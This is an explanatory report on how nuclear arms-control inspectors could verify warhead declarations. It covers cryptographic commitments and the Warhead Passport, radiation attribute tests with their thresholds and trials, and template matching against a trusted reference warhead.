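Inspectors need a list of warheads before they can choose a sample. A host could declare just its total number of warheads, or break the total down by type or by site. The most detailed declaration would list every warhead with its serial number, type, status and location. Detailed lists are much harder to falsify because inspectors can compare each entry with a real object, but states consider them the most sensitive.

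In practice, attempts to exchange even warhead totals have failed. In September 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that their countries would exchange data on their warhead stockpiles. The following June, the United States presented a draft covering current totals and the number of warheads dismantled each year since 1980. Russia declined to discuss it, and showed no interest in another American draft in 2000. Without declarations, governments had to rely on estimates. The National Academies noted in 2005 that official American estimates of the Russian stockpile could be off by up to 5,000 warheads in either direction.

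The National Academies did not think a list would make the United States or Russia much more vulnerable, because neither could destroy the other's submarines at sea. A list would be riskier for a state with a small arsenal on land. But if the two sides wait until they trust each other, the host will go on building and dismantling warheads, and inspectors will miss the chance to check those changes as they happen.

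### Sealed declarations

The National Academies proposed that the host give inspectors the full list at the start, in a form they could not read. The American physicist Richard Garwin had already suggested something similar in 1990 for declaring NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe (Perry, 2025, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*).

One way is to use cryptographic commitments, which researchers have since proposed for records of AI workloads as well. The host writes a record for each warhead, such as "serial number 0417, type B, bunker 12, in storage", and puts it through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The host gives these strings, called hashes, to the inspectors and keeps the records. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two records with the same hash, so the host cannot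 change a record later without the inspectors noticing. The inspectors cannot work out the record from its hash.

They could, however, guess what a record says. If there were 1,000 possible serial numbers, ten types, 500 bunkers and five kinds of status, only 25 million records would be possible. An ordinary computer could quickly hash them all and look for matches. To prevent this, the host adds a long random value to each record before hashing it, which creates far too many possibilities to search.

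During an inspection, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The host reveals those records and their random values, and the inspectors hash them again to confirm that the results match. They then go to the recorded locations, such as bunker 12, to see whether the right container is there. If they do this for 100 of the 1,500 records, they have the same 65 percent chance of finding a false one as before, and the other 1,400 locations remain secret. They do learn the total from the number of hashes, but the host could hide it by mixing in dummy records.

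The host can still commit to a false record, but it must decide whether to lie before it knows which records the inspectors will choose. It also cannot know what the inspecting country's intelligence agencies will discover in later years, when the false record would still be on file.

### An escrow for North Korea

In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) suggested using the idea to encourage reluctant states to declare their arsenals early. They later applied it to North Korea with the computer scientist Edward Felten. The United States had asked North Korea for a full declaration of its nuclear sites. To North Korea, such a declaration would look like a list of targets, which the Americans would still have if the talks collapsed.

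*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) divides a map of North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points, each roughly a mile from the next. North Korea would write a record of what was at every point, even if nothing was there. It would hash each record, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat the pairing until one hash was left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The final hash commits North Korea to all 151,200 records but is short enough for a diplomat to bring to the talks on a piece of paper. To reveal one record later, North Korea would supply it along with 18 other hashes, and inspectors could then recalculate the final hash without learning anything about the rest of the map.

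Each record can have layers that are revealed separately. North Korea, for example, might first disclose that a site was a weapons store, and give the number of warheads there only shortly before an inspection. It could release more as negotiations progressed.

The empty points on the map let inspectors test whether the declaration is complete. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would give North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the record for that point. If the record listed a site, the two sides would schedule an inspection for later. If it was blank, North Korea would have to allow a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. The method depends on the Americans knowing where to look. They would also learn from each answer whether their suspicion was right, so North Korea would probably insist on limiting the number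 of challenges.

The order of inspections matters too. Philippe and his co-authors accept that North Korea might prefer to choose the order, beginning with sites that were already known. The sampling formula would then no longer apply, because the host could leave its false records until last.

Hash functions can also become unsafe. The National Academies used SHA-1 as their main example in 2005 and reported that experts had found no flaw in it. Since then, as Philippe and colleagues point out, researchers have created two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. A host that could do this with warhead records could commit to two versions with one hash and later reveal the more convenient version. Newer functions do not have this known weakness, and if doubts arise about a function, a host can renew its commitments with a better one.

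A state could also use sealed declarations without a treaty partner. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, call this "demonstrative verification". In one of their examples, as summarized by UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, a state promises to limit its silo-based missiles. A public random number generator would help select which silos the state must show to be empty, and anyone could check the result in satellite images. This method relies on silos being fixed and visible from above, so it would be much harder to use for warheads in bunkers.

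### The Warhead Passport

A sealed list goes out of date as soon as the host moves a warhead. Perry and his co-author Daniil Zhukov designed the "Warhead Passport" to keep the list current. It developed from a proposal by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, whose staff demonstrated a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

Before the system starts, the two states agree on rules for how warheads may move and what may happen to them. Each then commits to a first record for every warhead it declares. After each event, such as a journey, a repair or a change of status, the warhead's owner creates a new record. This contains the time, the place, the warhead's status, the operation, the people responsible, the identity of certain components and the hash of the warhead's previous record. The hashes link the records in a chain, so altering an old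 record would break every link after it.

The owner hashes each field of the record separately, using a different random value for each, then combines the hashes into one commitment and sends that instead of the record. The owner can then reveal the location later, for example, without revealing the time.

With each commitment, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other side that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Here the claim is that the new record follows from the previous one according to the rules. The time must be later, the location must be on the agreed list, and any journey must take a plausible length of time. If the warhead changed hands, the record must list two different people. Perry and Zhukov use a type of proof called a zkSNARK, which is very short and which the other side can check almost instantly.

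Each side may occasionally challenge some of the other's commitments and ask to see particular fields. Perry and Zhukov give the example of an American warhead that goes in for maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. The United States sends one commitment when it marks the warhead inactive and another when the maintenance is finished. Russia cannot tell that the two are connected. If it later challenges the second and asks for the operation, the location and the link to the previous record, it learns that the warhead had maintenance in Texas and which earlier commitment belongs to the same warhead. From the rules, it can work out that the warhead was already in Texas and inactive at the time of that earlier commitment.

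Sometimes an honest owner will break the rules. For example, a blizzard might delay a Russian train by 24 hours, making the journey longer than the treaty allows. Russia could not produce the usual proof, so it would flag the record as an exception and reveal the reason. The United States could accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission. That decision depends on political judgment, and frequent exceptions would weaken the system.

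In tests on a rented cloud server, each 384-byte proof took about 37 minutes to produce, including preparation, and less than 25 milliseconds to check. Perry and Zhukov estimate that 30 years of records, at 10,000 updates a day, would take up about 22 gigabytes. Producing 10,000 proofs a day would require around 260 such servers if each worked on one proof at a time.

Much of the delay comes from each side's fear that the other's standard hash function might have a hidden flaw. The system therefore applies both an American and a Russian function and joins the two results, so the host cannot substitute a false record unless both functions fail. This protects secrecy less well, because a flaw that exposed either function's input would expose the record. A hash function designed for such proofs would need less than a hundredth of the computation, but both governments would have to trust it.

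### What a valid proof leaves open

The proofs check one update at a time. None of the rules that Perry and Zhukov list sets a maximum number of warheads, so their system as published does not prove that an arsenal is within a treaty limit. They present the fact that the commitments hide the number of warheads as an advantage, though the first batch would presumably reveal the number unless the host added dummies. To enforce a limit of, say, 1,550 warheads, the two sides would also need, for example, a declared total or a further proof that counted all the current records together.

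The system also relies on the host to enter accurate records. If the first record describes a hoax as a warhead, no earlier record can contradict it, and all the later proofs will be valid as long as the host reports every movement of the hoax accurately. The proofs will also be valid if the host invents a journey between two permitted places that takes a plausible time.

Perry and Zhukov reply that the United States and Russia already keep databases of their warheads, called DIAMONDS and AICMS respectively, and have strong reasons to keep them accurate. A state that loses track of its warheads risks theft or unauthorised use. Keeping a second, false set of records would be difficult, and foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancies. These are good reasons to believe that the host's own database is accurate, but weaker reasons to believe that the host has connected all of it to the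 treaty system, since a state could keep perfect records of some warheads and never declare them.

Inspectors can catch some false entries by opening random records and visiting the places they name. They must then match each record to an object, but the published design has no field for a tag number that they could read off a container, so the designers would have to add one. Perry and Zhukov present their system as a way to avoid intrusive inspections, but they also expect a treaty to combine it with on-site visits.

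Inspectors have no record to open for an undeclared warhead. How much this gap matters depends on the size of the arsenal. Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, is usually credited with the argument that verification must become stricter as stockpiles fall, because hidden weapons then matter more. Cliff and colleagues find the logic sound but observe that treaties have not followed it. The 2002 agreement between the United States and Russia, for example, had no verification provisions. Fifteen hidden warheads would add 1 percent to an arsenal of 1,500 but 30 percent to a declared arsenal of 50, and every proof about those 50 would still be valid.

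## How does an attribute test decide that an object is a warhead?

An attribute test checks whether the object in a sealed container has a few properties that every warhead or warhead part of the declared kind should have. The two sides agree beforehand on these properties, called attributes, and on a threshold for each, such as "more than 2 kilograms of plutonium". An instrument behind an information barrier then measures the object's radiation and shows inspectors only a green or red light for each attribute.

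An attribute test treats an object as a warhead if it has the measurable properties expected of one (Johnson, 2000, *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*). A useful attribute helps to separate the objects a treaty covers from those it excludes, and an instrument can measure it in a reasonable time. The existence of the property must not be secret, because the two sides have to discuss it. The measurement should also collect as little other information as possible. Some promising attributes fail in practice. For example, American designers hoped to test for gallium, because it is public knowledge that weapon makers add it to plutonium metal to stabilise it. They gave up because their detectors found no clear sign of gallium even in samples known to contain it.

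### What the instruments measure

Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, list ten attributes that the United States has proposed, often in cooperation with Russia. Four of them are the presence, enrichment and mass of uranium-235 and the mass of high explosive. The other six concern plutonium:

| Attribute | What the instrument measures | Threshold |
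|---|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Gamma rays at several energies typical of plutonium | All the chosen energies stand out clearly from the background |
| The plutonium is weapon-grade | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, from gamma rays | Below 0.1 |
| There is enough plutonium | Bursts of neutrons, combined with the ratio | Above 500 grams or 2 kilograms, depending on the system |
| The plutonium is old | Build-up of americium-241, a decay product | Produced before 1997 |
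| The plutonium is not oxide | Extra neutrons and a particular gamma ray, both typical of oxide | At least one of these signs is missing |
| The plutonium is symmetrical | Neutron counts in eight groups of detectors around the object | No group differs from the average by more than 15% |

Some of these tests are indirect. Weapon parts contain plutonium metal, but no radiation measurement can prove that plutonium of unknown shape is metal, so designers check for signs of oxide instead. The age test uses 1997 as its cutoff because an American-Russian agreement bars both countries from making weapons with plutonium they have produced since the start of that year.

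Inspectors measure the ratio of the two plutonium isotopes using a germanium detector, which records gamma rays with energies near 640 kiloelectronvolts (keV). Plutonium-240 emits gamma rays at 642.4 keV, and plutonium-239 emits them at 640.0 and 645.9 keV. Software separates the overlapping peaks and calculates the ratio from their sizes. The energies are so close that the container absorbs almost the same fraction of each, so inspectors do not need to know what it is made of. Lower-energy gamma rays would be less reliable because they are absorbed more easily. At 150 keV, 0.3 millimetres of lead absorbs half the gamma rays, compared with 5.2 millimetres at 600 keV.

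Plutonium also absorbs its own gamma rays. At 600 keV, 2.4 millimetres of the metal stops half of them, so most of those that reach the detector come from near the surface. If the composition is different deeper inside, the ratio will be misleading. Self-absorption also makes gamma rays a poor guide to mass. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built a system that used gamma rays to estimate the minimum amount of plutonium in an object. According to Göttsche and Kirchner, it estimated 290 grams for a solid ball that contained 2,230 grams.

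Neutrons escape more easily, so most systems use them to measure mass. A simple count is not enough, because it depends on three unknowns: how much plutonium-240 is present, how many further fissions its neutrons cause before they leave the metal, and how many neutrons come from reactions in oxide. The counter therefore records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes within a very short time. The standards organisation ASTM (2017) explains that these three rates are enough to solve for the unknowns.

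The instrument then calculates the total plutonium mass from the mass of plutonium-240. Suppose it measures 120 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays give a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.06. The object contains 120 / 0.06 = 2,000 grams of plutonium-239, or 2,120 grams of the two isotopes together. If the instrument overestimated the ratio by a tenth, at 0.066, it would calculate a total of 1,938 grams and the object would fail a test with a 2-kilogram threshold.

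Neutron counters are accurate on well-known samples. Savannah River National Laboratory (2025) found that two of its own measured plutonium-240 to within 2 percent in pure plutonium and about 8 percent in a mixed oxide. A warhead container makes the task harder. Göttsche and Kirchner simulated a 2-kilogram plutonium sphere in a standard storage container and found that the count rate was 33 percent higher than for the bare sphere. The packing slowed the neutrons, which made them easier to detect, and also scattered some back into the plutonium, where they caused more fissions. Inspectors can calibrate the counter with californium-252, a common laboratory source of neutrons. This is valuable because the host will not give them measurements of a real warhead.

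### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a genuine item contains 620 units of plutonium, the threshold is 500, and the measurement has a standard error of 10 percent, or 62 units. The item is 120 units, or 1.94 standard errors, above the threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the instrument will read below 500 and wrongly reject the item about 2.6 percent of the time. In 50 tests of such items, the chance of at least one false alarm is 74 percent.

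The host would like a lower threshold to avoid these false alarms, but that would make it easier for a hoax to pass. The table shows the results for the genuine item and for a hoax with 450 units, again with a 10 percent standard error.

| Threshold | Genuine item (620 units) wrongly rejected | Hoax (450 units) wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.02% | 87% |
| 450 | 0.3% | 50% |
| 500 | 2.6% | 13% |
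| 550 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 600 | 37% | 0.04% |

Only a more precise measurement can reduce both errors at once. If the measurement error comes only from the randomness of radioactive decay, measuring for four times as long halves the standard error. With a standard error of 5 percent and a threshold of 500, the instrument would reject the genuine item less than once in 10,000 tests and accept the hoax 1.3 percent of the time. But facilities have limited time for each container, and a longer measurement does not correct an error caused by shielding, because that error is the same every time.

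A threshold is easier to set when genuine and excluded items have very different values. Johnson reports that the American designers chose 0.1 for the isotope ratio partly to avoid referring to Russia's own definition of weapon-grade plutonium, which Russia treats as sensitive. The choice also left plenty of room for measurement error, which might be about 10 percent in the time available. Plutonium from civilian power reactors has a ratio of around 0.25, so even a reading 10 percent too low would be 0.225, and the plutonium would still fail. American weapon-grade plutonium is well below the threshold.

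A mass threshold close to the true mass can reveal that mass. In the example above, suppose inspectors know that the standard error is 10 percent and that the host will tolerate at most a 2.6 percent false alarm rate. If the host agrees to a threshold of 500, the inspectors can infer that its items contain at least 620 units. If they also believe that the host has accepted the highest threshold it can tolerate, they can infer that the mass is close to 620.

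Repeated tests can also reveal the mass, even if inspectors see only red and green lights. With a threshold of 600 units, an item that failed 37 of 100 tests would probably contain about 620. A host would therefore want to limit how often inspectors test the same item, or keep the threshold well below the true mass.

American designers avoided this problem in 2000 by setting the threshold at 500 grams, the published minimum for US plutonium pits, so a green light revealed nothing new. Göttsche and Kirchner suggest that a threshold this low might also compensate for shielding that makes the measured mass too small. But a hoax would need little more than 500 grams of plutonium to pass the mass test.

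### The Trilateral Initiative

The main effort to turn these ideas into an inspection system began in 1996, when the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started the Trilateral Initiative. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* explains that they spent six years working on a way for the two countries to place plutonium and uranium from weapons under IAEA monitoring while the material was still in classified form. The agency already had good instruments for measuring plutonium, but they would have revealed classified details to its inspectors.

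The technical experts chose three attributes: the presence of plutonium, an isotope ratio below 0.1, and a mass above a threshold. According to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), the three parties had still not set the mass threshold after four years of technical meetings, and thought it would probably differ between stocks of material.

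The American team demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. Langner and colleagues report that this system and the next one both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. Engineers took a long time to find the causes because secure mode hid the diagnostic information as well as the readings. The experts also doubted that inspectors could use such a complex system on every item in a large store. They considered simpler instruments that could screen more containers, and small radiation probes that would help show whether an item had stayed in its storage position.

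### The Los Alamos demonstration

On 16 August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos tested a real plutonium pit while Russian officials watched. Avens, Doyle and Mullen (2001) explain in *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* that the United States was helping to build the Mayak store for up to 34 tons of plutonium, and Congress wanted assurance about the plutonium's origin. Russia considered the plutonium's mass and isotopic composition secret.

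The instrument tested all six plutonium attributes in the table above. The scientists first measured two unclassified objects, an uneven arrangement of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide, so that the visitors could see the full readings. They then switched to secure mode, which hid the readings, and measured the pit. Afterwards, the Russians chose the oxide to be measured again, this time in secure mode, to check that the instrument gave the same results.

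The pit had the declared characteristics, and the scientists reported that they had released no classified information. These results were good evidence that an instrument could confirm the attributes of a genuine weapon part without displaying secrets, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a cheating host, because the Americans had built the equipment and supplied the pit, and both sides knew the pit was genuine.

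### The AVNG in Sarov

With American support, VNIIEF, a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, built the AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays), an instrument for the Trilateral Initiative. It was unfinished when the initiative ended in 2002. The United States and Russia completed it under a separate agreement, Yan and Glaser report. The AVNG tested for the initiative's three attributes, with a mass threshold of 2 kilograms.

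In *AVNG System Demonstration*, Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe a three-day trial in June 2009. The American observers could not enter the secure area, so they sat in a conference room, followed the work by phone and watched videos of it each afternoon. To make sure the videos were recent, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects to show on camera, such as an airline baggage tag, and asked them by phone to smile and wave at particular times.

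The Russian team measured three sealed plutonium sources made for the purpose. Two had a ratio of 0.07 and contained 1 kilogram and 3.5 kilograms of plutonium, and the third had a ratio of 0.25 and contained 1 kilogram. The team also measured an "imitator", which emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The instrument displayed its full readings in most of the tests. In one test, the team filled in the groove that marked a container as unclassified, so the instrument treated it as secret and showed only the lights.

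The lights were correct in all seven tests. When the team opened a door, cut the power or pressed the emergency button, the instrument shut down as intended. But seven tests are too few to establish a low error rate, because an instrument that gave the wrong result in one test out of ten would still have a 48 percent chance of being correct in all seven.

These sources were also fairly easy to classify, because none was close to a threshold. VNIIEF had made a fourth source that was almost exactly on both thresholds, with 2 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of about 0.10, but Kondratov and colleagues do not describe testing it. The team also did not measure any weapon parts, so the trial did not show how the AVNG would perform on the objects it was designed for.

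Other countries have built similar instruments. Yan and Glaser describe a Chinese system, completed in 2011, that measures the same six attributes as the one at Los Alamos. Britain and Norway jointly designed one that checks whether plutonium is present and what its isotope ratio is. They first tried it on a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt and sodium instead of plutonium, which let them work on the technical problems without discussing sensitive material.

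### Why uranium is harder

None of these instruments could confirm a weapon part that contained only highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235's main gamma ray, at 186 keV, is so weak that a fraction of a millimetre of uranium absorbs most of it, and a container can easily block the rest. If inspectors detect nothing, they cannot tell whether the uranium is absent or shielded.

Uranium enrichment is also harder to measure than the isotope ratio of plutonium. Inspectors would compare the 186 keV gamma ray with one at 1,001 keV from a decay product of uranium-238. A container absorbs much more of the first than the second, so software has to correct for shielding that the inspectors may know nothing about. The second signal is also weak because weapon-grade uranium contains little uranium-238. Göttsche and Kirchner cite measurements at Los Alamos on 200-gram and 1-kilogram uranium samples behind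 22 centimetres of plastic. Most results were within three standard errors of the true enrichment, but metal shielding would have interfered much more.

Ten kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent emit only about 16 neutrons per second, so inspectors would need an outside neutron source. If the object emits almost no neutrons on its own but many when irradiated, it probably contains uranium. Low-energy neutrons split mainly uranium-235, while high-energy neutrons split uranium-238 as well, so inspectors could in principle use both to determine the enrichment and mass.

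In practice, the result depends on how many neutrons reach the uranium and how fast they are moving when they do. Packing and high explosive slow them down, and slow neutrons cause fissions mostly near the surface. To correct for this, inspectors would usually need to calibrate the instrument on objects similar to the warhead, and the host would not let them examine those objects. In 2014 Göttsche and Kirchner judged that reliable methods for measuring uranium attributes were at an early stage. An American project was developing a system to measure uranium and high explosive as well as plutonium.

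### What else would pass?

One of the objects that passed all the AVNG's tests in Sarov was the 3.5-kilogram source that VNIIEF had made to test the instrument, not a weapon part. The green lights were correct, because the source contained more than 2 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, but many other things that are not warheads could contain that much too.

In *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control*, Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000) consider the difficulty of setting limits for each attribute the main weakness of attribute tests. Warhead designs vary so much that limits wide enough to include them all would also include other objects, or make it easy for a host to pass off a fake as a warhead. Tighter limits would help, but the most distinctive properties of a warhead, such as the dimensions of its parts, are secret, so the two sides could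 not negotiate useful limits for them.

Adding more attributes would exclude some of these objects, but not all. Johnson gives the example of plutonium from an American plant that would take pits apart and convert the material. This plutonium would be old, weapon-grade and plentiful, and it might still be metal. Of the attributes he discusses, only shape would distinguish it from an intact weapon part. Extra tests also make a genuine item more likely to fail. If six independent tests each wrongly reject 1 percent of genuine items, almost 6 percent of genuine items will fail at least one test.

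Supporters of attribute tests reply that inspectors would not rely on these tests alone. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* argues that some uncertainty is unavoidable because inspectors can never open a weapon. Inspectors can reduce that uncertainty with a chain of custody, ideally one that begins at a missile. To deceive them, a host would then have to put a fake warhead on the missile or defeat the seal, and the fake would also have to pass the attribute test.

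This reply is less convincing when inspectors have little custody evidence. Suppose all genuine warheads pass the test, and so do half of all hoaxes. If inspectors are already 90 percent sure that a container holds a warhead, a green light raises their confidence to 95 percent. If they start at 50 percent, perhaps because the container comes from a depot and they know nothing of its history, a green light raises their confidence only to 67 percent.

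An attribute test also makes cheating harder, because each hoax must contain real weapon-grade plutonium. Using kilograms of it in every hoax would be a serious sacrifice for a state with a small stock, but would matter much less to Russia or the United States. The 34 tons planned for Mayak would be enough for about 17,000 objects with 2 kilograms each.

Kane and colleagues recommend using attributes to check many items quickly, and comparing some of those items much more precisely with a warhead that inspectors already trust to be genuine. The information barrier would hide the exact values in both measurements, so the two sides would not have to agree on a range wide enough to cover every type of warhead.

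## How does comparison with a trusted warhead work?

In template matching, inspectors compare the radiation from a sealed container with a record of the radiation from a warhead they already accept as genuine. Weapon makers have long used the method on their own stock. Russian laboratories call these records "radiation passports". At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads, staff have used such records since 1994 to check that each container holds the right type of plutonium pit. Arms control is harder because inspectors have to be convinced that the first warhead is real, and the host cannot let them see the record.

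### From reference item to result

The two sides first choose a reference item, the warhead that later ones must match. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes how a portable American instrument, TRIS, then makes a template from it. The operator covers the sodium iodide detector with a tungsten shield, measures the background radiation, removes the shield and measures the warhead for a fixed time. A computer behind an information barrier sorts the gamma rays by energy into 16 or 17 groups, depending on the version, and subtracts the background. The template is the set of remaining counts, one for each group.

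The host and the inspectors then put the template under joint control. Each side supplies a secret random number, and the computer uses both to produce a digital signature for the template, then stores the signed template on a small write-once memory chip. If anyone alters the data, the signature will no longer match, and neither side can forge a new one without the other's number. The signature does not hide the data, so the two sides also have to keep the chip where neither can reach it alone. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) suggests a safe with two combinations, one for each side. Alternatively, the host could keep the template and give inspectors a hash of it, which they would check against the template each time the host used it.

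To test another warhead, the operator repeats the measurement under the same conditions, including the same type of container. Staff at Y-12, a Tennessee plant that handles uranium weapon parts, make a separate template for each combination of part and container type, according to Mullens, Mattingly and colleagues in *Automated Template Matching Method for NMIS at the Y-12 National Security Complex*.

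Finally, the computer applies a statistical test that both sides have agreed on beforehand. TRIS calculates a score called the reduced chi-square:

χ² = (1/ν) × Σ (mᵢ − tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here mᵢ is the new count in energy group i, tᵢ is the template's count, σᵢ² is the variance expected between two genuine items, and ν is the number of independent comparisons. Two warheads of the same type should score about 1. TRIS reports a match if the score is below 4.

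The variance includes an allowance for differences between genuine warheads. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) lists an allowance of 1 percent for the main gamma rays of plutonium-239 and uranium-235. The allowance is 20 percent for americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages, and 30 percent for uranium-232, whose amount varies between batches of uranium.

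Suppose the template has 10,000 counts in one group and the new warhead has 10,300. The randomness of radioactive decay contributes about 20,300 to the variance, and a 1 percent allowance adds 100², or 10,000. The group then adds 300² / 30,300, or almost 3, to the sum. With a 20 percent allowance, it would add only 0.02. A wide allowance lets old and new warheads match but makes that group nearly useless for catching a fake.

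Choosing the limit on the score involves a similar compromise. If the comparison uses 14 groups and the variances are correct, a limit of 2 would wrongly reject 1.4 percent of genuine warheads, and an honest host would have about an even chance of at least one failure in 50 inspections. A limit of 3 would reject about one in 8,000 genuine warheads, and a limit of 4 fewer than one in a million. The National Research Council suggested 2 or 3. A false rejection would be awkward to resolve because neither side could show the other the readings to explain what had gone wrong.

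### The trials at Pantex

*Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) summarises trials of three kinds of instrument at Pantex. The instruments clearly distinguished different types of weapons and parts, but identifying an individual item was very difficult.

One was TRIS's predecessor, the Radiation Identification System, which also used a sodium iodide detector. Sodium iodide detectors measure gamma-ray energies about 15 times less precisely than germanium ones, but they are cheap, rugged and need no cooling. In a related test at Pantex, staff moved weapons and parts past a fixed detector in a hallway at about 4 miles an hour. A few seconds of data were enough to match items to the right type, according to the *Interim Technical Report on Radiation Signatures for Monitoring Nuclear-Warhead Dismantlement*, which scientists at three American weapons laboratories wrote after the Helsinki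 summit of March 1997.

The most detailed published figures come from later tests of TRIS. The National Research Council gives these scores for five types of weapon, labelled A to E, and for some pits and secondaries:

| Object measured | Template A | Template B | Template C | Template D | Template E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon A (three items) | 0.8–0.9 | 90–92 | 31–32 | 7.7–8.5 | 42–45 |
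| Weapon B | 496 | 0.8 | 140 | 336 | 491 |
| Weapon C | 63 | 43 | 0.9 | 34 | 128 |
| Weapon D | 11 | 102 | 26 | 0.6 | 46 |
| Weapon E | 55 | 174 | 86 | 31 | 1.0 |
| Pit A | 558 | 91 | 319 | 547 | 794 |
| Pit E | 858 | 203 | 566 | 821 | 1,071 |
| Secondary A | 52 | 118 | 88 | 64 | 66 |
| Secondary E | 27 | 156 | 77 | 22 | 6.4 |

All seven correct pairings scored 1.0 or less, and the other 48 scored at least 6.4, so any limit from 2 to 4 would have separated the two groups. In other tests, with templates made from pits and secondaries, the only failures were in telling apart parts with very similar designs. The National Research Council did not consider this a problem, since a treaty would rarely require distinguishing nearly identical items.

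These results are strong evidence that TRIS can tell one real design from another, but weaker evidence that it can detect hoaxes, because none of the objects in the table was built to imitate a type A weapon. Seven correct pairings are also too few to show how often genuine warheads would fail. Tewell says that setting the tolerance properly would require measuring many matching and non-matching items.

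Brookhaven National Laboratory built another of the instruments, the Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET), around a germanium detector. Because this detector records gamma-ray energies in much finer detail, and therefore more of the host's secrets, Brookhaven designed CIVET with an information barrier from the start. American scientists demonstrated it to Russian colleagues in 1997. Tewell reports that CIVET could distinguish between types but does not give scores like those for TRIS.

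Oak Ridge National Laboratory began developing the Nuclear Weapons Identification System (NWIS) in 1984, mainly for uranium parts, which emit little radiation of their own. It was later renamed the Nuclear Materials Identification System. The operator puts a small californium source on one side of the container and detectors on the other. Each time a californium nucleus splits, the instrument records when neutrons and gamma rays reach the detectors. Gamma rays that pass straight through arrive first, then fast neutrons, then radiation that has scattered or come from new fissions inside the object. The pattern of arrival times depends on the object's materials and shape.

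In one blind experiment, NWIS correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and parts. In another, in August 1997, testers gave it reference measurements of six types of plutonium part and then presented five containers with false labels. The instrument showed that every label was wrong and that one container held a neutron source and no weapon plutonium. This tested the ability to detect cheating better than the TRIS trials did, though swapping labels is much simpler than building a convincing fake.

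Mullens and colleagues report that in routine use at Y-12, the software usually picks the correct template and occasionally reports a tie between two. They build most templates from about a dozen short measurements, partly to capture small differences in where staff place the source and detectors.

Experts disagree about how much NWIS reveals. An early account from Oak Ridge, *Nuclear weapons identification system*, calls it nonintrusive because it does not expose design information. The National Research Council says the data would contain information about the mass and geometry of the nuclear parts, so the instrument would need an information barrier. Yan and Glaser found that it apparently did not have one.

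### Is the first warhead genuine?

If the reference item is fake, the instrument will accept every copy of it and reject real warheads. The laboratories' *Interim Technical Report* assumed that someone had already established that the weapons were genuine, and called this step "a difficult and important issue". It expected the problem to be manageable in the United States but harder in Russia.

The usual answer is to take the reference item at random from a deployed missile, since a host is unlikely to arm its missiles with hoaxes. Suppose a host has 400 missiles, each with one warhead of the same type, and has put hoaxes on 20 of them. If inspectors pick one missile, they have a 5 percent chance of choosing a hoax. If they pick three and the computer compares the warheads with each other, the chance that all three are hoaxes is about one in 9,000. There is a 14 percent chance that the sample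 contains both kinds and the mismatch exposes the fraud. To have an even chance that all three are hoaxes, the host would need to put hoaxes on about 318 missiles, leaving only 82 with real warheads.

This argument assumes that the host cannot replace the warhead after the inspectors choose the missile. New START inspectors did not see the crew prepare the missile, which was acceptable because they were only counting covered objects. For a reference item, inspectors would need to confirm that the object they were given came from the chosen missile, and keep it under seal until the measurement. Otherwise the host could keep real warheads on all its missiles and still supply a hoax as the reference item.

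The host must also have deployed warheads of the type that inspectors want to check. Many retired and tactical warheads are in depots, where inspectors have less reason to trust them. The National Research Council's fallback, which it considers less satisfactory, is for the host to present several weapons of the same type and let inspectors choose one. Kane and colleagues suggest measuring many depot items that the host has declared to be the same type and deriving the template from all of them. The *Interim Technical Report* describes a smaller version in which inspectors pick three to five items and the computer checks that they are alike and not empty before storing the average of their measurements.

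Comparing more items makes it harder to hide a few hoaxes among real warheads, but it does not help if every item is a hoax of the same design. The National Research Council considered whether a host might replace every weapon of one type with hoaxes and move the real ones to secret sites, and thought this unlikely. That is probably right for an important deployed missile, but the swap is easier to imagine for an old type of weapon that the host no longer needs to keep ready. Inspectors could partly guard against this by running an attribute test on the reference item.

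Missiles also carry complete warheads, not separate pits and secondaries. Pit A's TRIS score against the template for weapon A was 558, because the rest of the weapon changes the radiation that reaches the detector. Inspectors who wanted to check parts after dismantlement would therefore need templates for those parts as well. They could make these templates by following a reference warhead through dismantlement under an unbroken chain of custody, but the *Interim Technical Report* said that this problem needed more thought.

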